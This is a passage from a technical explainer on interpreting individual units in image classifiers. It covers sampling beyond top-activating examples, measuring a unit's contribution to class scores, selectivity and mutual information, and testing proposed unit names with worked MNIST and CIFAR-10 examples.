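The low-activation examples also helped in all four tests with a second vision model, SigLIP 2, by 1.7 to 6.9 percentage points. The gains were smallest on ImageNet, where the classes differ so much that the high-activation examples alone may rule out most wrong guesses. Telling birds apart depends on details, and a bird that doesn't activate the feature shows which details are irrelevant.

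This suggests choosing some of the low images for their similarity to the top ones. The top inputs for the unit described in the first section were almost all 2s, so it could have been responding to either the round stroke at the top or the straight one at the bottom. The 2s with the lowest activations could show which. If they have a normal round top but a curly base, the straight stroke is the better guess. The lowest digits of any kind might all be 1s, which would be much less informative.

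### How much of a unit's effect the top inputs carry

Most published rows show between five and twenty images. Oikarinen and Weng measured how much of a unit's effect on the network such a row covers. They took ResNet-50 and the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, set one channel to zero at a time (an ablation), and recorded what changed for each image. The impact of unit k on an image x is

I_k(x) = (ΔAcc − ΔL) / 2

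ΔAcc is zero if the unit makes no difference to whether the network classifies x correctly. Otherwise, it is +1/N if the network is right only with the unit and −1/N if it is right only without it, where N is the number of images that the complete network classifies correctly. ΔL is the loss on x with the unit minus the loss without it, divided by the network's total loss on all images. A positive impact means that the unit helps.

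They then ranked the images by the unit's activation and calculated what share of the total impact came from the highest-ranked images, ignoring the sign of each impact. If every image had an equally large impact, the top 10% would account for 10% of the total.

| Highest-ranked images | Number of images | Share of impact, all layers | First layer | Last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 15 | 0.258% | 0.054% | 0.319% |
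| 0.2% | 100 | 1.52% | 0.32% | 2.01% |
| 2% | 1,000 | 10.2% | 2.7% | 13.6% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 31% | 12% | 39% |
| 50% | 25,000 | 77% | 55% | 85% |

The 15 highest-ranked images have, on average, almost nine times the impact of a typical image, but showing only those 15 leaves out more than 99.7% of the unit's total impact. Even the lower half of the ranking accounts for 23%.

The measure probably overstates the role of ordinary images. If a channel's activation is usually around 1, setting it to zero changes the network's computation on nearly every image, including those on which the activation is typical. For a sigmoid unit, the results would also depend on the unit's sign, which is arbitrary, because an activation of 0 in one version of the unit is 1 in the flipped version.

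A large share of impact outside the row matters when the images there show something different, as in an example from Oikarinen and Weng. Unit 136 in the last stage of ResNet-50 has snowmobiles, skis and sleds among its highest-ranked images, but at lower activations the images show dogs and similar animals. Someone who looked only at the highest-ranked images would conclude that the unit responds to snow and would miss the dogs. Sled dogs could explain the combination. Unit 140, which they also show, responds to birds throughout, but to different kinds at different activations.

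Researchers call a unit with several unrelated meanings polysemantic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of this field, applies the term only when two distinct concepts both produce large activations and changing those activations affects the model's behaviour on both. The pictures of unit 136 alone don't establish that it meets this definition, because they don't show that the dog-level activations influence decisions about dogs.

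There is similar evidence from language models. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* ([the 2025 paper]), which studied a Llama model, reports that when one neuron responds to several concepts, each concept tends to have its own range of activations, with limited overlap.

In *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025), a neuron's activations for each concept form a roughly bell-shaped distribution, so moderate activations can be as informative about one concept as the highest activations are about another.

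Chen and colleagues show six images per row, which would be 0.06% of a 10,000-image test set. If ResNet-50's figures applied, those six would account for about 0.5% of a unit's impact. That estimate may be far off for a small classifier. An ImageNet class has 50 validation images, or 0.1% of the total, while a CIFAR-10 class has 1,000 test images, or 10%, so a unit that separates airplanes from everything else can be highly active on many more images. Because a sigmoid levels off at 1, the top six may also have the same activation as several hundred other images and no more impact than they do. Their share could then be as low as 0.06%.

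Yet the six images might represent the rest better than they would on ImageNet. If the unit responds to a thousand airplanes for the same reason, six of them are enough to suggest that reason. We can only find out by looking further down the ranking.

### Sampling beyond the top

The simplest remedy is to draw a few images at random from the top thousand. In CIFAR-10's test set, that is 10% of the images, the size of one class. If a unit separated airplanes perfectly, its top thousand would all be airplanes. If only five of a random dozen are airplanes, the unit also responds strongly to other classes, even if its six highest images are all airplanes.

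A further step is to show images from every range of activations. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) recommended real images for this purpose, because synthesising an image usually gives one extreme example, whereas a dataset contains images that activate a unit to every degree. Many later methods still describe only the highest activations. According to *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026), researchers who describe units with logical formulas such as "(cat or car) and white" commonly use the highest 0.5% of activations, though some divide the activations into ranges by clustering.

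*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) draws 100 examples for each language-model feature from across the feature's whole range of activations. It divides the activations into 20 bins and gives each activation in a bin of n activations the weight 1/n^0.9. The bin's total weight is then n^0.1, so a bin with 1,000 times as many activations as another is only about twice as likely to supply the next example. The sample therefore includes a fair number of rare, strong activations as well as common ones.

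There are objections to showing images with such low activations. Golimblevskaia and colleagues sample the full range because their features are meant to have one meaning each. For ordinary neurons, whose activations are often noisy, they consider top examples a sensible choice. Ji and colleagues warn that low activations can lead to ambiguous interpretations, and people do find moderate activations hard to predict. But leaving out the ambiguous images gives a clearer description of only a smaller part of what the unit does.

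Purely random samples avoid bias towards the highest activations, but they work only when the relevant images are common. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that a small random sample often contains no example of a rare concept. If 0.1% of images show the concept, a random sample of 100 will contain no example about nine times out of ten. On CIFAR-10, 20 random images include at least one airplane 88% of the time, so random samples are much more useful for the small classifiers.

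For rare concepts, Oikarinen and colleagues sample images with unequal probabilities. In one version, an image's chance of selection grows with the square of its distance from the unit's average activation. This favours both ends of the ranking, and the chances stay the same if a sigmoid unit's output is flipped. A better version also uses a second model's prediction of whether the image shows the concept, and it matched the accuracy of uniform sampling with about one-thirtieth as many images. An average computed from such a sample has to give the over-represented images less weight, or the extremes will dominate it.

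*Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) directly compares top and random examples. For neurons that respond to images, descriptions based on five of a neuron's top 20 inputs scored 0.160, against 0.140 for descriptions based on five random inputs. The score measures how well a description predicts activations on five other inputs from the same top 20. This test favours the top examples, so the small difference is only weak evidence for using them.

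Clustering addresses another problem, which is that a unit's top inputs can mix several meanings. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) took the 1,000 validation images that activated a hidden unit most, 2% of the total, and grouped similar images together. In the lowest layers, the groups looked much alike. Higher up, they differed in pose and colour, then in the number of objects, and finally in the kind of object. The grouping method, k-means, always produces the number of groups requested, so getting ten groups is not evidence that a unit has ten meanings. Ji and colleagues chose the number using a measure of how compact and separate the groups are. The method in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), which studies language models, samples inputs at a series of high activation percentiles, clusters them and describes each cluster separately.

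Bağcı and colleagues group a unit's top inputs by what caused the activation instead of by how the inputs look. For each top input, they multiply the activation of every unit in the previous layer by its weight into the unit under study, which gives a list of how much each earlier unit contributed. They then cluster inputs with similar lists, using the data to determine the number of clusters. On DINOv2, a large vision model, they used the clusters to split units into parts that add up exactly to the original. This raised a score for how coherent the top inputs are from 36 to 65 without changing the model's accuracy.

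This is easy to apply to a network with one hidden layer, because the previous layer is the image itself. For an MNIST unit, the list contains each pixel's value times its weight. Two 5s that activate the unit through different strokes then fall into different clusters, while a 5 and a 6 that share the relevant stroke can fall into the same one. For the airplane classifier, the list shows which patch counts raised the sum, which a reader can't tell from the photographs alone.

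For 10,000 probe images, a layout with six images per row could look like this:

| Row | Ranks to draw from | How to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 1 to 6 | all |
| Rest of the top 1% | 7 to 100 | at random |
| Rest of the top 10% | 101 to 1,000 | at random |
| Middle | 4,501 to 5,500 | at random |
| Bottom 10% | 9,001 to 9,994 | at random |
| Lowest | 9,995 to 10,000 | all |

That makes 36 images per unit, or 2,160 for all 60 units of the classifier for 0s. Skipping units whose spread times readout weight is close to zero reduces that number. The rule for the random draws should be the same for every unit and fixed before anyone looks at the images, because redrawing a row until it looks coherent would bring back the bias that the random draw is meant to remove.

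## Measuring what a unit contributes to each class

A hidden unit with a large readout weight and a widely varying activation moves the classifier's score a lot, but it may move the score as much for 3s and 8s as for 0s. To measure how much a unit helps tell classes apart, we have to compare its contributions on different classes.

### The gap between average scores

Take a classifier for 0s with the score f(x) = w_1 g_1(x) + … + w_K g_K(x) + b. Let m_k be unit k's average activation on 0s and r_k its average activation on all other digits. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the average score on 0s is

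w_1 m_1 + … + w_K m_K + b

and the average score on the other digits is the same expression with r_k in place of m_k. Subtracting one from the other removes the offset:

mean score on 0s − mean score on the rest = w_1 (m_1 − r_1) + … + w_K (m_K − r_K)

The equation is exact for any probe set. Each term w_k (m_k − r_k) is one unit's share of the gap between the two average scores. Here are the shares for a made-up classifier with four units:

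| Unit | Readout weight | Mean on 0s | Mean on the rest | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.60 |
| B | 3.0 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| C | −1.5 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.825 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The whole gap is 2.575, of which A provides 62% and C provides 32%.

Unit B has the largest weight and adds 2.10 to the score of an average 0, more than any other unit. But it also adds 2.04 to the score of an average digit of any other kind, so it acts almost like part of the offset.

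Unit C helps distinguish 0s from other digits by being inactive on 0s. It lowers the 0 score by 0.90 on average for images of other digits and leaves it almost unchanged for images of 0s. Its top inputs would contain hardly any 0s, so someone looking for "the units that recognise 0s" would probably overlook it.

Unit D separates 0s from other digits better than any other unit, and its top inputs could all be 0s, but the classifier barely uses it. A unit with a weight near zero may therefore still carry information about the class. When Chen and colleagues label units "neutral" because of their weights, the label describes how the classifier uses those units and may be wrong about what activates them. In a network that learns all ten digits at once, D could even have a large negative weight in the score for 6s, where it would help rule out 0s.

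The shares don't depend on the arbitrary sign of a sigmoid unit. Flipping the unit reverses the signs of both its weight and m_k − r_k, so their product stays the same. A share is negative when the unit narrows the gap, and the other units' shares then add up to more than 100%.

*Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) ranked the 2,048 units in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 without the subtraction. For each class, it averaged a unit's activation over the images that the network assigned to the class, then multiplied the average by the unit's weight for that class to get the unit's average contribution to the class score. In the example above, this ranking would put B first with 2.10 and C last with −0.075. It shows which units contribute most to a class's score, but these may not be the units that distinguish the class from others. The rankings with and without the subtraction may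 agree closely in a network whose units are inactive on most images, because r_k is then near zero.

A unit that ranks high for a class may not respond to the object itself. Singla and Feizi showed people the top inputs of the five highest-ranked units for each of 232 ImageNet classes. For 160 of the 1,160 pairs of unit and class, most of the people said the unit responded to the background or to a separate object. In *DiG-IN*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) studied one such unit for the class "fiddler crab". They used an image generator to edit real photographs so that the unit's activation rose or fell while the crab stayed nearly the same. Raising the activation added sand and lowering it removed sand, and the network's confidence in "fiddler crab" changed dramatically. Such an edit also changes other units, so the result is better evidence that sand affects the network's confidence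 than that this one unit does.

The identity works for any two groups of images. If the classifier often confuses 0s with 6s, comparing those two digits is more useful than comparing 0s with everything else. Unit C averages 0.60 on the other digits, but it could average only 0.05 on 6s, in which case it would not help distinguish them from 0s. One can also compare the 0s that the classifier accepts with those it rejects to see which units contribute to the errors.

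Averages can hide a unit that matters on only a few images. Suppose a unit has a weight of 4.0 and an activation of 0.9 on a tenth of the 0s and zero on everything else. Its share of the gap is only 0.36, but it adds 3.6 to the score of those 0s, which may be enough to determine the answer.

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, looked for such minorities in ImageNet. For each training image of a class, they listed every unit's contribution to the class score. They then computed the principal components of these lists, which are the combinations of contributions that vary most from image to image. One component for hummingbirds picked out photographs with a bird feeder, which appears in 15% of that class's training images. In Singla and Feizi's network, the five leading components for hummingbirds picked out clearly different groups of photographs, while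 the five units with the highest average contributions picked out groups that resembled one another and didn't reveal the feeder.

### When readout weights can be compared

Within one sigmoid classifier, readout weights can be compared as upper limits on how much each unit can change the score. A unit's actual effect can be far below its limit, as with B.

A ReLU's readout weight sets no such limit. For any positive number c, ReLU(c·z) = c·ReLU(z), so we can multiply all the weights and the offset going into a unit by 10 and divide its readout weight by 10 without changing the classifier's score for any image. If B were a ReLU, this would lower its readout weight from 3.0 to 0.3 and raise its average activations from 0.70 and 0.68 to 7.0 and 6.8. Rescaling units this way can therefore completely reorder a list of ReLU units sorted by readout weight without affecting the classifier's scores.

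B's share of the gap is still 0.06 after the rescaling, because the factors of 10 cancel. They also cancel in the earlier check for units that hardly affect the score, which multiplies the spread of a unit's activations by its readout weight.

Training often includes a penalty on squared weights, which favours one scale for each unit. The penalty is lowest when the squared weights going into the unit add up to the same total as those coming out of it. Activations can still differ in size between units, so the readout weights of two units still aren't directly comparable.

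There is a second complication in networks that score several classes at once. Most of them turn the scores f_1, …, f_C into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_c = exp(f_c) / (exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_C))

Adding the same amount to every class score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. If a unit has weights of 5.0, 5.2 and 4.8 for three classes, the network would therefore behave identically with weights of 0, 0.2 and −0.2, even though the original weights seem to show strong support for all three classes. Before comparing units, we should centre each unit's weights by subtracting their average over the classes.

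Centring may change little in practice. With the usual loss for softmax networks, the gradients for a unit's weights add up to zero over the classes, so plain gradient descent keeps the average of those weights at its starting value, which is usually near zero. Other training methods don't guarantee this, and centring takes one line of code, so it is still worth doing. Centring would be a mistake for separately trained yes-or-no classifiers like those of Chen and colleagues, because each of them compares its own score with zero.

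### Class selectivity and mutual information

A unit's share of the gap depends on both how much its activation differs between classes and how much the classifier uses that difference. Measuring the activation difference separately lets us recognise a unit like D.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted an index from neuroscience for this purpose. They averaged a unit's activation over the test images of each class, took the class with the highest average, μ_max, and compared it with the average over all the other classes, μ_rest:

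selectivity index = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

For a convolutional channel, they first averaged the activation over all positions. If activations are never negative, the index runs from 0, for a unit with the same average activation on every class, to 1, for a unit that is active on only one class. Rescaling a ReLU unit's activations doesn't change the index.

If 0s are the highest class for units A, B and D, their indices are:

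- A: (0.90 − 0.10) / (0.90 + 0.10) = 0.80
- B: (0.70 − 0.68) / (0.70 + 0.68) = 0.014
- D: (0.95 − 0.05) / (0.95 + 0.05) = 0.90

The unit that the classifier hardly uses has the highest index. C's highest class must be some other digit, so we would need C's average for each digit to compute its index.

Mutual information measures how much we learn about the class of an image from the activation of a unit. Let Y be the class and T the activation, sorted into a few bins. The uncertainty about T is its entropy, H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t), in bits. The mutual information is the amount by which this uncertainty falls, on average, once we know the class:

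I(T; Y) = H(T) − H(T | Y)

The definition is symmetric, so this is also how much knowing the activation reduces the uncertainty about the class. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, computed it for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used two bins, with the border at 0.5 for sigmoids and at 0 for ReLUs, and found that more bins made no significant difference.

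In the example, suppose the four units are always fully on or fully off, so that their average activations are also the fractions of images on which they are on. Suppose also that 10% of the images are 0s, and let Y be "0" or "not 0". Unit A is on for 18% of all images, which gives an entropy of 0.680 bits. It is on for 90% of 0s and 10% of other digits, and the entropy within each group is 0.469 bits. The mutual information is therefore 0.680 − 0.469 = 0.211 bits. A unit that separated 0s perfectly would reach 0.469 bits, which is the full uncertainty about whether an image is a 0.

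| Unit | Share of the gap | Selectivity index | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.60 | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.014 | 0.0001 |
| C | 0.825 | not given by the averages | 0.09 |
| D | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

The index and the mutual information agree on the order of A, B and D, but they can disagree sharply about units that respond to several classes. With ten equally common digits, a unit that is on for exactly one digit has an index of 1 and carries 0.47 bits about the digit. A unit that is on for five digits and off for the other five has an index of 0.38 but carries 1 bit, because it halves the possibilities. Morcos and colleagues found that batch normalisation, which standardises each channel's activations during training, lowered the selectivity of channels in CIFAR-10 networks but raised the channels' mutual information with the class.

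The selectivity index can also be high for a unit whose activation hardly changes. A unit with an average of 0.02 on 0s and exactly zero on everything else gets an index of 1. The index also depends on the sign of a sigmoid unit, which is arbitrary. With just two classes, "0" and "not 0", unit C has an index of 0.85. The flipped version of C has averages of 0.95 and 0.40, which give an index of 0.41, but its mutual information is the same.

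The mutual information estimate depends on how the activations are binned. A sigmoid unit with an activation of 0.9 on every image of a 0 and 0.6 on every other digit separates 0s from the other digits perfectly. But with two bins split at 0.5, all its activations fall in the upper bin, so the estimate is zero. Finer bins would fix this but would require more images.

It also scores each unit separately, so two identical units each get full credit, although the second adds nothing. Two units can also be uninformative separately but informative together, for example if an image is a 0 exactly when both are on or both are off. Amjad and colleagues found signs of duplication in their MNIST networks, where individual units in the deeper layer carried more information than units in the earlier layer. A deeper layer as a whole can't carry more information about the class than the layer that feeds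 it, so the deeper units probably repeat each other more. Amjad and colleagues advise against comparing these measures across layers.

Neither measure includes the readout weight, so neither can show that the classifier uses a unit. The size of a unit's incoming weights can't replace the readout weight. Morcos and colleagues found no correlation between a channel's selectivity and the size of its filter weights in an ImageNet network, and a negative correlation in a CIFAR-10 network. Ablation can test whether selective units matter more for accuracy.

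### Contributions in earlier layers

The identity holds only for the last hidden layer, because units in earlier layers have no readout weight. How much an earlier unit changes the score depends on the other units' activations on the same image.

The simplest replacement is the gradient, ∂f/∂g_k, the rate at which the score changes with the unit's activation. Multiplying the gradient by the activation estimates the unit's contribution on one image. In the last hidden layer, the gradient is the readout weight, so the estimate is w_k g_k(x).

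In earlier layers this estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose the rest of the network turns a unit's activation g into the score 1 − ReLU(1 − g). The score rises from 0 to 1 as g goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. On an image where g is 2, the gradient is zero, so the estimated contribution is also zero, even though the unit produced the entire score.

Integrated gradients avoid this by moving all the activations in the layer from a baseline, often zero, to their actual values in small steps. The method averages each unit's gradient over these steps and multiplies the average by the change in the unit's activation. In the example, the gradient is 1 for half the way from 0 to 2 and 0 for the other half. The average is therefore 0.5, which gives the correct contribution of 0.5 × 2 = 1.

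With enough steps, the contributions of all the units in a layer add up to the score minus the score at the baseline. If we average each unit's contributions over the 0s and subtract its average over the other digits, the results again add up to the gap between the average score on the 0s and the average score on the other digits. The baseline score cancels as long as every image has the same baseline. The choice of baseline still affects how the gap is divided among the units in earlier layers, but not in the last hidden layer.

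In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) used this method with ten steps to measure each channel's contribution to the highest class score in ResNet-50, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. In every layer they examined, the contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than the activations were. These channels come after a ReLU, so their activations can't be negative, but their contributions can be. A strongly active channel may therefore be lowering the score.

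They also found that a channel in an early layer often raises the score at some positions in the image and lowers it by a similar amount at others, so its total contribution can be close to zero even when the network depends on it heavily. Adding up the positive and negative contributions separately is a safer way to judge whether an early channel matters. The positive and negative contributions became less correlated in deeper layers.

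### Ranking images by contribution

Sorting images by a unit's contribution instead of its activation shows nothing new about how the small classifiers with one hidden layer use the unit. The contribution is the activation multiplied by w_k, which is the same for every image, so a positive weight keeps the order and a negative weight reverses it. Unit C's weight is negative, so the images with the highest contributions are those with the lowest activations.

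When a network scores several classes, ranking images by a unit's contribution to each image's own class can give a different order from ranking them by activation. Suppose a unit has a centred weight of 0.5 for trucks and 2.0 for ships. A truck with an activation of 0.9 gets a contribution of 0.45, while a ship with an activation of 0.4 gets 0.8, so the ship ranks higher by contribution despite its lower activation.

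In earlier layers, the two lists can differ even for a single class. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, proposed ranking images by contribution there. They compute contributions, which they call relevance, by starting from the class score and passing it backwards through the network. Each unit divides the amount it receives among the units that feed it, in proportion to how much each of them added to its input sum:

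R_i←j = (a_i w_ij / z_j) R_j

Here a_i is the activation of the earlier unit i, w_ij is the weight from i to the later unit j, z_j is j's input sum, and R_j is the relevance that j received.

A unit can be strongly active on an image yet have little relevance to the class score. Suppose a later unit computes ReLU(g_1 − g_2), where g_1 and g_2 are the activations of units 1 and 2. An image with g_1 = 5 and g_2 = 5 gives zero, so unit 1 contributes nothing to the score through the later unit. An image with g_1 = 2 and g_2 = 0 gives 2. Sorting by unit 1's activation ranks the first image higher, although unit 1 affects the later unit's output only on the second. Activation and relevance are related but far from interchangeable for one strongly active unit in a ResNet, where Achtibat and colleagues report a correlation of 0.547 between them.

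Ranking inputs by relevance instead of activation changes the top inputs of one channel in VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier. The images with the highest activation were brightly coloured cars and vegetables with a coarse pattern. Of the ten classes with the highest average activation, eight were kinds of car or van and the other two were bananas and artichokes. The leading classes by relevance were alligator, limousine and crocodile. On the top alligator image, the channel was the second most relevant in its layer and had 5.1% of the total relevance, counting negative amounts as positive. On the image that activated it most, an ambulance, it ranked 27th with 0.8%. The network seems to use the channel's response to coarse patterns mainly for reptile scales, which the activation ranking doesn't show.

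Achtibat and colleagues picked this channel as an illustration, so we can't infer from it how often the lists differ this much. The relevance values also depend on the propagation rule, and researchers use several variants.

Neuhaus and colleagues used contributions to search for images outside the class. They sorted the 9 million photographs of OpenImages by how much the bird-feeder component contributed to the "hummingbird" score, and checked the 625 highest-ranked photographs that their network had classified as hummingbirds. Of these, 77 contained no hummingbird, and three other networks had made the same mistake. Many of these photographs showed red flowers. Looking only at the top training images of hummingbirds couldn't have revealed that the flowers are enough by themselves to produce this classification.

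More recent methods often choose units by their contributions but still choose images by activation. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) collects highly activating image patches to find out what a unit encodes, and separately computes relevance scores for the unit's part in each prediction. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses integrated gradients to select the units that contribute most to one prediction, then visualises what those units respond to.

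*FaCT* (2025) reports no distinguishable difference between pictures of where in an image a concept's activation comes from and pictures of where its contribution comes from. The comparison covers only regions within an image, so activation and contribution could still select different images.

Results from language models suggest that the inputs that activate a unit don't fully show how it affects the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) reports that descriptions based on top-activating inputs were usually better than output-based descriptions at identifying what triggers a feature, but generally worse at capturing how the feature changes the model's output.

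Achtibat and colleagues recommend looking at both lists. For an MNIST classifier with one hidden layer, printing each unit's share of the gap beside its highest and lowest images is enough. For a deeper CIFAR-10 network, the report should show the two lists side by side and name the class that each contribution refers to. If a channel's strongest activations come from trucks and its largest contributions from ships, a label based on the trucks alone would miss most of what the network uses the channel for.

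## Naming what the images share and testing the name

After ranking images by activation or by contribution, a person or a model has to look at them and guess a phrase for what they have in common, such as "airplane" or "round upper stroke". The guess is easy to make, but other guesses usually fit the same images equally well.

### Why several names fit one row

Suppose the six images that activate a unit most in a CIFAR-10 classifier all show airplanes against the sky. "Airplane" fits all six, but so do "sky", "flying object", "pale upper half" and "dark horizontal bar on a smooth background". Adding more photographs of airplanes in flight doesn't help to choose between these names, because the new images fit all of them too.

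The images' small size makes this worse. In a photograph 32 pixels wide, an airplane that spans half the frame is 16 pixels long, and its tail is two or three pixels high. We can recognise the airplane from its outline, so we tend to name the object, but we can't see whether the six images share some smaller detail. MNIST has the same problem with strokes that occur together, such as the top and base of a 2.

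### Testing two names against each other

To choose between two names, we need images that fit one name and not the other. For "airplane" and "sky", that means sorting images into four groups and averaging the unit's activation in each. Here are the averages for an invented unit:

| | Sky | No sky |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| No airplane | 0.80 | 0.10 |

Sky raises the average activation by 0.55 (from 0.35 to 0.90) when the picture contains an airplane and by 0.70 when it doesn't, for an average effect of 0.625. An airplane raises the activation by 0.10 when there is sky and by 0.25 when there isn't, for an average effect of 0.175. Because sky has the larger effect, "airplane" is the wrong name for this unit, even though every one of its top images shows an airplane. Those images rank highest because the airplane adds 0.10 to the already high activation that sky produces.

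Class averages would not have revealed that the unit responds to sky rather than to airplanes. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 airplane images in the test set contain sky, but only 1,800 of the 9,000 other images do. The unit's average activation is then 0.845 on airplane images and 0.24 on the others, so it looks strongly selective for airplanes.

CIFAR-10 has no labels for sky, so somebody has to add them by hand, but the test needs few images. If activations within each group have a standard deviation of 0.25, 25 images per group give each average effect a standard error of 0.05, which is precise enough to tell 0.625 from 0.175. The person labelling the images should not see their activations, because they could easily settle borderline cases, such as whether a strip of grey above a runway is sky, in favour of the answer they expect.

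The test has two weaknesses. Photographs of airplanes without sky probably differ from the others in more than the sky. For example, the airplane may be parked and photographed from close up. The test also compares only the names that someone thought of. A unit named "sky" could be responding to blue or to smoothness, and separating those would take another table with blue walls and grey skies.

On MNIST, we can fill all four groups from a single digit by erasing strokes, because the background is empty. For the unit that Szegedy and colleagues labelled "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke", we can use a whole 2, its top alone, its base alone and a blank image. In a classifier with one hidden layer, it is best to compare the input sums a_k·x rather than the activations, because each stroke adds a fixed amount to the sum. If the top adds 3.0 and the base adds 0.5, the activations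 are 0.97 for the whole digit, 0.95 for the top, 0.62 for the base and 0.50 for the blank. Because the sigmoid levels off, the base raises the activation by 0.12 without the top but only 0.02 with it, even though it adds 0.5 to the sum both times.

### Precision and recall of a name

A name can also be too broad or too narrow. We can treat it as a prediction that images which fit the name activate the unit strongly and other images don't. The name's precision is then the share of fitting images that activate the unit strongly, and its recall is the share of strongly activating images that fit the name. The two terms swap if we instead treat the unit as a detector of the named thing. Both measures depend on what counts as strong activation, so researchers should fix that threshold before anyone proposes a name.

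Suppose 100 digits in the MNIST test set activate a unit strongly, and all of them are zeros. "Zero" then has a recall of 100%, and a row of top inputs of any length up to 100 would seem to confirm it. But the test set contains 980 zeros, so the name is right for only about a tenth of them. The other 880 never appear among the top inputs. Comparing some of them with the top 100 might show that the unit responds to narrow, slanted zeros. If 130 digits fit that description and 95 of them activate the unit strongly, the two names compare like this:

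| Name | Digits that fit | Strongly active among them | Precision | Recall | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 980 | 100 | 10% | 100% | 0.30 |
| Narrow, slanted zero | 130 | 95 | 73% | 95% | 0.83 |

The last column is the correlation between whether a digit fits the name and whether it activates the unit strongly. It is high only if precision and recall are both high.

Most human evaluations of names have measured only recall. Evaluators show people a unit's top inputs beside a proposed name and ask how well the name matches. Oikarinen and colleagues criticise this method for ignoring both the lower activations and the images that fit the name without activating the unit. For the unit above, "digit" would score as well as "zero" on such a test. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, ran two sanity checks on the common measures. Many failed because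 their scores did not change even after massive changes to the labels recording which images show the named thing.

### Scoring names on every level of activation

The correlation also works without a threshold. Let a_i be the unit's activation on image i, and let c_i be 1 if the image shows the named thing and 0 if it doesn't. With μ for an average and σ for a standard deviation, the correlation is the average over all images of

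((a_i − μ_a) / σ_a) · ((c_i − μ_c) / σ_c)

Computing the activations takes little time, but people have to supply the labels. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) estimate that labelling all 50,000 ImageNet validation images to test one name for one unit costs about $600. They cut this cost by sampling images with unequal probabilities, as described earlier. The final version of the paper reports that this reduces the number of images needed by a factor of about 13, down from the factor of 30 in the 2025 draft.

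The online workers who labeled the images were wrong about 23% of the time, so when an object is rare, their wrong marks can far outnumber their correct ones. If 50 of 50,000 images show the object, one worker would correctly mark about 38 of them and wrongly mark about 11,500 others. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore combine several workers' answers using Bayes' rule. Suppose an image has a 5% chance of containing the object before anyone has looked. If three out of three workers say they see it, the probability rises to 66%. If two out of three say they see it, the probability is only 15%, although a majority vote would count the object as present. In the main study, the starting probability for each image came from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a phrase fits an image.

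They used these methods to compare five ways of naming units automatically, on 100 units each from ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. For each of the 1,000 pairs of unit and name, three workers labelled 180 images, at a total cost of $2,160. To choose the five methods, they had first scored a larger set with SigLIP alone in place of the workers. The selected methods got these correlations in that cheaper test:

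| Method | Where the name comes from | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | a fit to the whole range of activations | 0.241 | 0.297 |
| CLIP-Dissect | a word list matched to images by an image-and-text model | 0.190 | 0.185 |
| INVERT | the class label that best separates high from low activations | 0.187 | 0.134 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | a language model's description of the top images | 0.153 | 0.105 |
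| MAIA | a language model that runs its own experiments on images | 0.140 | 0.150 |

Linear Explanations also came first with human labels, with a correlation of about 0.2. The comparison isn't entirely neutral, because Oikarinen and Weng devised that method and it uses SigLIP. In the 2025 draft, however, the method also came first when SigLIP wasn't used to combine the workers' answers. It probably did well because it was the only one of the five designed to explain moderate activations as well as high ones. The methods based on language models tended to produce overly specific names, because they concentrate on the top images, and the quality of their names varied more from unit to unit.

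Even the winning correlation of 0.2 is low. It means that knowing whether an image fits the name accounts for about 4% of the variation in the unit's activation. In the invented example, "zero" reached 0.30 even though it was wrong about nine zeros out of ten. The two correlations aren't strictly comparable, because real activations come in degrees and the workers' mistakes lower the correlation further.

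### Predicting activations from example images

People may learn more from the images that most activate a unit than they can express in a short name. We can test this by showing people those images, without a name, and asking them to predict the unit's activation on new images.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues used such a test in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) to find out whether people can tell which part of an image matters for a unit's activation. They made two copies of an image that strongly activated a unit and covered part of each with a plain square of 90 by 90 pixels. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. People saw nine reference images for the unit and had to choose the copy with the higher activation, so guessing would be right half the time.

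The experiment also addressed a long-standing argument for synthetic images, which a program produces by adjusting pixels until the unit's activation is as high as possible. In photographs, dog eyes nearly always come with dog faces, so a row of photographs can't show which of the two activates the unit. A synthetic image should contain only what raises the activation. If so, people who see synthetic images should do better at this task.

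Fifty online workers took part for each type of reference image, and the two first authors also did every trial as experts:

| Reference images | Workers correct | Experts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67% | 69% |
| Real photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Some of each | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for the key patch | 66% | 70% |
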